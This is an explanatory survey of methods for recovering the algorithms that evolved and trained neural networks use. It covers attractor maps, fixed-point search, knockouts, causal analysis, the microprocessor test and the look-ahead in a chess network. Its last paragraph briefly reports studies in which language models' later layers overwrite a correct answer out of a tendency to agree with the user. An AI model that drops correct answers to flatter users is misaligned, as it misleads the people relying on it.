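Beer concludes that the decision is a process spread over time, and that it makes little sense to say the agent decides first and acts afterwards. The test supports this for the agent's behaviour but is less conclusive about the network, because switching the shape also changes all later input. An agent could have settled on "circle" internally and still avoid the object because the diamond's map pushes it away. The result therefore shows how late new evidence can change the outcome, which isn't necessarily when the network first distinguishes the shapes.

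Other tasks lead to more clearly separated steps. In *The Dynamics of Associative Learning in Evolved Model Circuits* (2007), Phattanasri, Chiel and Beer evolved agents that had to learn which of two smells announced edible food, under a rule that reversed unpredictably. They held the input to a successful three-neuron network constant to find its attractors, then recorded its state at the end of each smell and each reward or punishment signal. The recorded states fell into separate clusters. By treating each cluster as a single state, they obtained a finite-state machine that switched between two cycles, one for each rule. A continuous network can therefore carry out an algorithm with discrete steps, although the finite-state machine describes the network only at the recorded moments.

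### One agent analysed in two ways

Beer and Williams studied how dynamics and information relate in *Information Processing and Dynamics in Minimally Cognitive Agents* (2015). Their agent watches one falling object without moving, then must catch a second object if that object is smaller than the first and avoid it otherwise. To do this, the agent needs to remember the first object's size and compare the second's with it.

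The information analysis measured how information about the two sizes was spread across the neurons over time, and how it was combined in the decision. The dynamical analysis treated the sensory input at each moment as fixed, as in the frozen-object map, and found the attractors for that input. Early in the second object's fall there was only one attractor, and the network's state moved towards it in every trial. Later, a bifurcation produced two attractors, one for catching and one for avoiding, and the state went to one or the other depending on where the first object had left it.

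Both accounts describe the same overall sequence of remembering, comparing and deciding, and Beer and Williams regard them as complementary. In a deterministic network the two are directly linked, because a neuron carries information about the first object's size only if different sizes leave it in different states.

The flow shows whether the neuron's memory will last, which mutual information does not measure. Suppose that two equally likely sizes leave the self-exciting neuron at 3.9 and 4.1. The neuron then holds 1 bit about the size, as it would if the two states were 4.1 and 4.3. But the unstable point at 4 separates the first pair, which moves apart to 0.17 and 7.83, while both states in the second pair go to 7.83 and soon become indistinguishable in practice. However, the flow does not depend on how often each size occurs, so it is not enough to determine how much information the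 neuron carries on average.

*Information and dynamics in brain body environment systems*, a talk abstract from the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences, reports that some strategies evolved for this task depend strongly on the body and others hardly at all. When a strategy depends strongly on the body, the agent's position might hold part of the memory, which an analysis of the neurons alone would miss.

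Moioli, Vargas and Husbands, in *Synchronisation effects on the behavioural performance and information dynamics…*, combined the two approaches in a variant of the task with circles and squares. A network of 15 coupled oscillators controlled the agent, and one parameter set how strongly they synchronised with each other. They measured transfer entropy and corrected it using shuffled data. Networks with a definite but moderate tendency to synchronise were better at reorganising themselves for different situations. Unlike Beer and Williams's study, this one compares whole classes of network instead of explaining how one network produces a decision.

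### Finding fixed points in larger networks

Simulating a network until it settles finds its stable fixed points, and running the equations backwards finds points that are unstable in every direction. Neither method finds saddles, which are stable in some directions and unstable in others. Yet a saddle often marks the boundary between two outcomes, as the unstable point at 4 does for the single neuron.

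Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, solved this problem for trained recurrent networks with hundreds of neurons. They write the network's equation as dx/dt = F(x), where x is the list of all neuron states, and define

q(x) = ½ |F(x)|².

This is half the squared speed of the activity. It is zero at every fixed point, stable or not, so an ordinary optimisation program can search for fixed points by making q as small as possible:

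1. Run the network on its task and record its states.
2. Start a search from many of these states, and in each case change x to reduce q.
3. If q reaches zero, within numerical precision, record a fixed point. If it stops at a small positive value, record a slow point.
4. Calculate the Jacobian at each point and find its eigenvalues.

For the single neuron with an input of 1.1, the search can stop at s = 2.24, where q is about 0.0006 (with time in units of τ). Sussillo and Barak call such a point the "ghost" of a fixed point. Slow points are useful because a network needs to hold a value only as long as the task requires, and a very slow drift makes no difference over that time.

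Each eigenvalue describes how a deviation in one direction changes over time. If its real part is clearly negative, the deviation fades. If the eigenvalue is close to zero, the deviation persists, so that direction can serve as a memory. At a saddle with a single positive eigenvalue, the corresponding direction represents a choice, because where the activity ends depends on which side of the saddle it leaves from.

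The first test was a network of 1,000 neurons that had to remember three bits. Brief pulses on three inputs set the bits to +1 or −1. From 600 starting states, the search found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of the three bits. Another 16 were saddles with one unstable direction, and two had four unstable directions and no obvious use. To check whether the network used the saddles, Sussillo and Barak gradually increased the size of one input pulse. The activity passed closer to a saddle with each increase, then switched to the new memory. This is stronger evidence than the map alone because it links a saddle to a change in behaviour.

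The second network, with 200 neurons, had to produce a sine wave at one of 51 frequencies, set by a constant input. Each input produced a different fixed point in the middle of the oscillation, with two unstable directions. The imaginary part of the eigenvalues for these directions closely matched the required frequency. This agreement was not guaranteed, because the activity circled far from the fixed point, but Sussillo and Barak confirmed that the linear term was at least twice as large as the next term along all 51 paths.

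A third network, with 100 neurons, had to output the average of the last two input pulses, which requires storing two continuous values. The trained network had a plane of slow points, each with two eigenvalues near zero, and only two true fixed points, whereas a designer might have used a plane of stable fixed points. To test whether the slow points explained the network's behavior, the researchers replaced the network with a series of linear approximations, using the nearest slow point at each moment. After a new pulse, the approximation stored the new value well, with a mean squared error of 0.0067, but was less accurate at moving the previous value into the place of the older one, with an error of 0.074.

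The search needs only the network's equation and its derivatives, so it works whether evolution or training set the weights. For networks that update in discrete steps, the analyst replaces F(x) with the change in state over one step. A Markov Brain's gates jump between 0 and 1, so it has no useful derivatives, and the analyst uses a state-transition diagram instead.

### A clock inside a trained agent

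*A deep reinforcement learning agent trained for interval timing exhibits similarities to biological systems* (2025) raises the question of what counts as an attractor. Pednekar, Garrido and colleagues trained an agent to watch video frames and mark every fourth one. It received a reward for each correct mark and a penalty for a wrong or missed one. Its recurrent layer had 256 units, most of which oscillated with a period of four frames. Principal component analysis found two combinations of units that accounted for 86% of the variation in activity.

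Any network that acts on every fourth frame must contain something that repeats every four frames, so the period itself is not surprising. A counter that resets would have the same period. A test with a blank video was more informative, because nothing on the screen could mark the time. The oscillation continued and the agent earned the maximum reward of 5, so the network was generating the rhythm itself. With other videos, the average reward was between 4.59 and 4.99. Pednekar and colleagues say that videos with more change between frames affected performance slightly, but the relation is loose, because the agent still earned 4.76 on the video with by far the most change.

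These results suggest a limit cycle but don't establish one. Each episode lasted only 20 frames, or five intervals, and a slowly fading oscillation could look the same over that time. Pednekar and colleagues analyzed frequencies and principal components but didn't search for fixed points. A stricter test would be easy with the blank video, because the input is constant. An experimenter could run the network for several hundred frames, disturb the activity, and check whether it returns to the same loop.

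### Inputs that never stop changing

A map of attractors shows where the activity would go if the input stayed constant. This works well if the network responds much faster than its input changes, because the activity then stays close to the current fixed point. In the three-bit memory, the pulses were brief and the network had time to settle between them, so Sussillo and Barak could leave the input out of the search. They leave the analysis of networks during a changing input to future work.

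If the network is slow, a trial may end before it reaches its final state. For the self-exciting neuron with an input of 1.1, the map shows only the high state. But in a trial that lasts ten time constants, the neuron is still below 4 at the end and returns to the low state when the input stops. The circle-catching agent performs its whole task while its network is still moving towards states it does not reach before the object has moved on. For such networks, the analyst has to combine the map for each fixed input with recordings of the actual paths, as Beer did.

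Plots of these paths can also mislead. A plot can show only two or three of a network's 16 or 1,000 dimensions, so two paths that cross in it may be far apart in another dimension. Beer chose the variables that gave the clearest picture, then confirmed in other projections that the bundles met. Analysts often plot the first principal components, which are the directions with the most variation, but a small signal in another direction may determine the outcome. In the three-bit network, the first three components showed the memories clearly, but the effect of the input pulses lay largely in other directions. Sussillo and Barak therefore used a second plot, with one axis along the input, to show how a pulse switched the memory.

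The flow of the network alone can even lead an analyst to the wrong category. When Beer held objects still at a vertical distance of 75 units, the agent correctly centred itself under a circle and avoided a diamond. At 50 units it did the opposite, so an analyst who tested the network only with stationary objects at close range would conclude that it had evolved to catch diamonds. This situation never arises in a normal trial, because the agent has already centred itself under the circle or moved away from the diamond by the time the object is that close.

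## Checking that the recovered algorithm is the right one

An analyst can use knockouts, information measures and state maps to propose an algorithm, such as "remember the last input, and report a change if the new one differs from it". The proposed algorithm will fit the observations it was based on, but other algorithms may fit them too. To test it, the analyst has to use it to predict something new, such as the network's answers to unfamiliar inputs, the effect of an intervention on the network's internal states, or the result of replacing some of the network's parts with the proposed algorithm.

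### Predicting answers and errors

Correct answers are weak evidence that a network uses a particular algorithm, because every algorithm that solves the task gives the same answers. Suppose an experimenter evolves change detectors on inputs that never contain two 1s in a row. A change detector can apply XOR to the current and previous inputs, but XOR and OR differ only when both are 1. A circuit that uses OR instead, firing if either input is 1, therefore also gets a perfect score.

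A three-step flash distinguishes the two circuits. The XOR circuit correctly reports the start and the end, while the OR circuit reports a change on every step of the flash and on the step after it. Correctly predicting these errors in advance is stronger evidence for the OR algorithm than more correct answers on short flashes would be.

The end-time rule accounts for the duration-judging networks' errors on tones the networks never encountered during evolution, but the researchers found the rule by studying those errors. Beer's experiment with wider diamonds was a stricter test because he predicted the agent's mistakes before looking for them.

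If a Markov Brain is deterministic, the analyst can completely check a proposed state machine against it. The analyst starts both together and tries every possible input from each pair of states they reach, until no new pairs appear. If their outputs match on every transition, they match for input sequences of any length. The change detector and its two-state machine reach four pairs of states, and their outputs match on all eight transitions. For a network of 16 neurons with one sensor, comparison with a two-state machine takes at most 131,072 steps.

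### Reconstruction from behaviour

*RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a hidden program language models can recover from its behaviour alone. It used 75 programs, written by language models, that play five games, including poker. In each of five rounds, the analyst model watched the hidden program play 20 opponents, could write up to five opponents of its own as probes, and revised its reconstruction. The score compared the reconstruction's actions with the hidden program's in the same game situations, using games the analyst had not seen.

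Across twelve models, the reconstructions closed between 34% and 72% of the initial distance between a simple starter program and the target. Probing helped some models more than others. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average remaining distance for DeepSeek v4 Pro was 0.26 without probes and 0.20 with them. For GPT-5 the distances were 0.16 and 0.15, and for two weaker models probing made little difference. GPT-5 wrote opponents that survived long enough to draw the target into varied situations, while one of the weaker models often submitted an opponent that stood still. Most models ran only once per target, and repeated runs of one model varied considerably in three of the five games, so the smaller differences may be noise.

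The recovered programs were useful even when they were partly wrong. Language models given one of these programs wrote better strategies against the target than models given only the rules, but worse ones than models given the target's real code. Usefulness is therefore poor evidence that a reconstruction is correct. Rahmani and colleagues also point out that different programs can behave almost identically over a limited number of games.

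### Different mechanisms with the same behaviour

For some pairs of mechanisms, no input can reveal the difference. The following circuit also detects changes, but it replaces the memory neuron M with a neuron R, which works differently:

D(t+1) = S(t) XOR R(t) XOR D(t),

R(t+1) = R(t) XOR D(t).

R holds the input from two steps ago, and D shows whether the input changed on the next step. Together they determine the previous input, which no single neuron stores. If all neurons start silent, this circuit and the original produce the same output for every input sequence.

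Only an intervention inside the circuit can tell them apart, and not every intervention will do:

| Test | Original circuit | Alternative circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Any input sequence | All answers correct | All answers correct |
| Flip the memory neuron (M or R) once | Next answer wrong, later ones correct | Next answer wrong, later ones correct |
| Flip D once, after reading the answer | No errors | Next answer wrong, later ones correct |
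| Replace the memory neuron with a program that supplies the previous input | 100% correct | 50% correct |

Flipping D distinguishes the two hypotheses because only the alternative circuit uses its own last answer, whereas both predict the same result when the memory neuron is flipped. The replacement in the last row works in the original circuit because M holds the previous input. In the alternative circuit, the same replacement makes the output repeat the input one step late. Replacing either whole circuit with the two-state machine would change no answers, so it would test only the behaviour.

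Evolution also produces different mechanisms for the same task. In *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, Albantakis (2021) evolved Markov Brains with up to four hidden neurons to guide an agent along a path where symbols at the bends indicated a left or right turn. In the easiest condition, where the two symbols had fixed meanings, all 50 runs produced a brain that completed every path. When the meanings changed between trials, so that the agent might have to learn them each time, 31 of 50 runs succeeded with two symbols and 16 of 50 with four.

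Each of these 97 brains had at least one hidden neuron that fed back into itself. Some had only feed-forward connections between different neurons, while others had loops through several hidden neurons. Both kinds of wiring occurred in all three conditions. All 97 brains also completed two new paths.

The task was designed to require memory for the meaning of the symbols, but brains could complete the paths without it. Two of the 16 successful brains in the four-symbol condition had no working connection from either symbol sensor, so they must have found their way without reading the symbols. However, path completion is a coarse measure, and two agents could complete the same path with different movements. The experiment therefore shows that brains with perfect scores can use different mechanisms, and the two change detectors show that even systems that give identical answers may do so.

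### Tracing an action to its causes

An analyst may also want to know why a network acted as it did on one occasion. Albantakis describes a method for this, called actual causation, which considers every set of neurons at one time step as a possible cause of a state at the next. In simplified form, the strength of a possible cause x of an effect y is

α(x, y) = log₂ [ p(x | y) / p_cut(x | y) ],

where p(x | y) is the probability of x given the effect, and p_cut(x | y) is the same probability after the analyst has cut the link between them in the place where the cut makes the least difference. The probabilities come from setting the network to each of its possible states equally often. The actual cause is the set with the greatest strength.

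In the example run of the change detector, D fires at time 5, after S was 1 and M was 0 at time 4. Given that D fires, S is equally likely to have been 0 or 1, so S alone has a strength of zero, and so does M. Together, S = 1 and M = 0 have a probability of 1/2 given that D fires and 1/4 after any cut. Their combined strength is therefore log₂ 2 = 1 bit, which makes the pair the actual cause.

The analyst can then trace M's value of 0 at time 4 back through the copy gate to S, which was 0 at time 3. This shows that D fired at time 5 because the input was 0 at time 3 and 1 at time 4.

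Transfer entropy misses this cause because it is zero from S to D and from M to D. Actual causation finds it because it evaluates combinations of neurons. It also uses interventions and applies to a single step instead of averaging over a recording. It can detect the constant neuron K, which recordings cannot reveal. Whenever the AND gate that reads S and K turns M on, K = 1 has a causal strength of 1 bit.

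Recordings and interventions also gave different results for the path-following brains. Albantakis calculated how much uncertainty about the hidden and motor neurons remained once the last four sensor readings were known. When calculated from recordings, this uncertainty was close to zero in the easiest condition and about 1 bit in the other two, and it varied little between brains in the same condition. When calculated from imposed states, it varied considerably within each condition. The recordings mainly reflected the task's demands, while the interventions also showed differences between the mechanisms.

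Albantakis also measured how much of the direct cause of each movement lay in the hidden neurons rather than the sensors. This share varied widely within every condition, although all the brains completed the paths. The method requires the network's full transition table, which is feasible with four hidden neurons but quickly becomes impractical as networks grow. Setting every state equally often also gives weight to states that the network never visits, so a causal strength calculated this way may not describe the network's normal operation.

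### A microprocessor with a known design

A method of analysis should give the right answer when that answer is already known. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested several neuroscience methods in this way on a simulation of the MOS 6502, a processor in early computers such as the Apple I. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed its 3,510 transistors and their connections accurately enough for the simulation to run video games. Jonas and Kording recorded the simulated chip as it started Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated each game as a behaviour.

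Engineers understand this chip at several levels. It repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, often by changing the contents of a register, a store that holds one byte. An arithmetic unit adds and subtracts these numbers. It contains adders, which consist of logic gates, which in turn consist of transistors. The test was whether standard methods would lead to an explanation of this kind:

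| Method | What it recovered | What it missed or got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one transistor at a time | Which transistors each game needs | What the transistors do |
| Granger causality between regions | Some real influences between parts of the chip | One real influence in Pitfall; it also reported a false one in Donkey Kong |
| Dimensionality reduction | The clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | How the chip processes instructions |

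Removing single transistors had no effect in 1,565 cases and stopped all three games in 1,560. The other 385 mattered for only one or two of the games. These transistors carry out simple functions, such as parts of an addition, that happen to matter when a particular game starts, so it would be misleading to call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors". Jonas and Kording expect that such a result would not generalise to other games.

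The Granger causality analysis used activity averaged within each of five regions, much as a brain recording averages over many cells. It correctly found that the decoder influences the status bits and that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations. But in Donkey Kong it wrongly indicated communication between two independent parts of the decoder, and in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

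Jonas and Kording used dimensionality reduction to summarise the activity of all the transistors as six components, then compared these with 25 known signals in the chip. Two components followed the two phases of the clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing. These signals are important, but knowing they exist does not explain how the chip adds two numbers or chooses its next instruction.

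Other methods gave similarly misleading results. A few transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen, as if they were specialised for vision, although none of them was directly involved in setting that brightness.

Jonas and Kording acknowledge that brains differ greatly from processors and that this calls for caution, but they argue that many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse. The chip is deterministic, has only one type of transistor and allows any experiment.

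The choice of behaviour is a more serious problem. Starting a video game uses many of the chip's functions at once, and Jonas and Kording concede that removing transistors might have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. Evolved motion detectors are better suited to removal experiments because their only task is one simple function.

Jonas and Kording also applied the methods in a routine way, without a specific hypothesis about the design, to see what explanations they would suggest. They think that testing the right structure would be fairly easy once someone had proposed it. Their results are therefore strong evidence that these methods can fail to suggest the right explanation, but weaker evidence about whether experiments can confirm one.

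### Building an idealised replacement

One mark of understanding a part of a system, according to Jonas and Kording, is being able to replace it with a synthetic component. Levine, van Dijk and Kay (2026), in *AutoHebb*, describe a related procedure for small networks:

1. Train progressively simpler networks to find the simplest one that can do the task.
2. Record the activity and weights of a successful network.
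3. Idealise components where this does not affect performance. If necessary, train the network again with the idealised component fixed in place.
4. Write out the equations of the idealised network and simplify them into an algorithm.

They used gradient descent rather than evolution, but an analyst could do the same with Markov Brains by evolving them again with fewer gates. Their networks change some of their own weights while performing a task. In one task, the network learned which item ranked higher in neighbouring pairs from a hidden ranking of eight items. It then had to judge pairs it had not seen, for example by inferring that A ranks above C because A ranks above B and B ranks above C.

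The simplest successful network had a single layer:

y = (w + P(t)) · x.

Here x contains the codes of both items, each a list of d = 100 random values of +1 or −1. The fixed weights w are +1 for the first item and −1 for the second, and the changeable weights P start at zero. The network in effect gives each item a score and subtracts one from the other, and the sign of the output y determines the choice. After a wrong answer, the changeable weights change by −ηyx, where η is the learning rate. After a correct answer, they stay the same. If η = 1/d, the change exactly reverses the output for that pair, so an output of −3 becomes +3.

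The idealised network predicts that learning should work far outside the training range. In simulations, it could learn rankings of up to about 5d/4 items, or 125 when d is 100. The networks in the main experiments were trained on eight items and still performed well with 20.

Another result shows that the simplest network's algorithm, though sufficient for the original task, does not fully explain the larger networks. The larger networks, trained only on single rankings, could also combine two separately learned rankings after seeing one pair that linked them. One version judged new pairs across the two rankings with 92% accuracy. Levine and colleagues found that this ability seems to require changeable weights in two layers, but the simplest network has them in only one.

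Idealisation can also remove details that matter. In the trained networks, the signal that controls learning declines gradually when the same pair appears repeatedly, whereas in the idealised network it drops to zero as soon as the answer is correct. Levine and colleagues say that the original control signal may produce patterns of behaviour that the idealised version lacks. To check for this, an analyst would have to compare the trained and idealised networks' errors during learning as well as their final accuracy.

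### When a working algorithm does not determine the answer

Even a correctly identified algorithm may not determine what a network finally does. The neural network in the chess program Leela Chess Zero suggests moves, normally to guide a search. Jenner and colleagues showed in 2024 that the network itself looks ahead. In puzzles it solved, its internal activity represented later moves of the winning line, and disrupting this activity made the correct first move less likely.

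In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined how the preferred move changed across the network's 15 layers. They passed the activity after each layer to the output stage, skipping the remaining layers. In many puzzles, the correct move was preferred after an intermediate layer but not after the last one. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles" for closer study.

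The look-ahead still worked in these puzzles. One attention connection carried information from the destination of the third move to the destination of the first. In 61.6% of the forgotten puzzles, cutting this connection had a larger effect than cutting all 4,095 other connections in the same attention head at once. A simple decoder could predict the third move from the network's activity with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

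The network tended to replace the winning move, often a sacrifice, with a quieter one, and its later layers increasingly favoured safe positions. Sandmann and colleagues therefore shifted the activity of a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. With this change, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, and the share it solved in a general set rose from 88.6% to 92.4%.

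This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the errors. But besides restoring forgotten solutions, the intervention let the network solve about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, and it caused some new mistakes. Sandmann and colleagues do not identify the mechanism behind the preference, and they ran the causal experiments on only one network.

A program that chose moves by look-ahead alone would solve the forgotten puzzles, which the network gets wrong. The 2024 study could not reveal this difference because it analysed only puzzles that the network solved. A test of a proposed algorithm should therefore include cases where the network fails.

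### From ten gates to large models

The same reasoning applies to networks of any size. In a chess network, as in a change detector, an experiment is informative when competing explanations predict different results. Removing one component at a time can miss a backup in either kind of network, and in language models the backup may become active only after the removal.

A complete check is possible for a 16-neuron Markov Brain because a computer can go through its whole transition table. No such table is possible for the chess network, which has 768 values for each of 64 squares, or 49,152 values, after every layer. Researchers have to test a sample of positions instead and report how often an explanation holds. An algorithm that accounts for most of the sample may still fail on a kind of input that the sample does not contain.

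It is also harder to choose which parts to examine in larger systems. In a circuit of ten gates, the gates are an obvious choice. The microprocessor's transistors are easy to identify, but explaining how it works requires describing registers and adders, each made of many transistors. Removing single transistors did not reveal these larger units, and nobody has a reliable list of the corresponding units in a language model.

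One advantage of large trained networks is that their output changes smoothly with their internal activity. This let the chess researchers calculate which direction of change would make the network less cautious. An analyst can't do this for the gates of a Markov Brain and has to find a useful intervention by trial and error.

It is only partly clear whether the chess result applies to language models. Sandmann and colleagues cite studies in which a correct answer could be read from a language model's intermediate layers, but later layers replaced it under the influence of false examples or a tendency to agree with the user. They leave open whether the same happens to solutions that a model computes step by step, as in mathematical reasoning.
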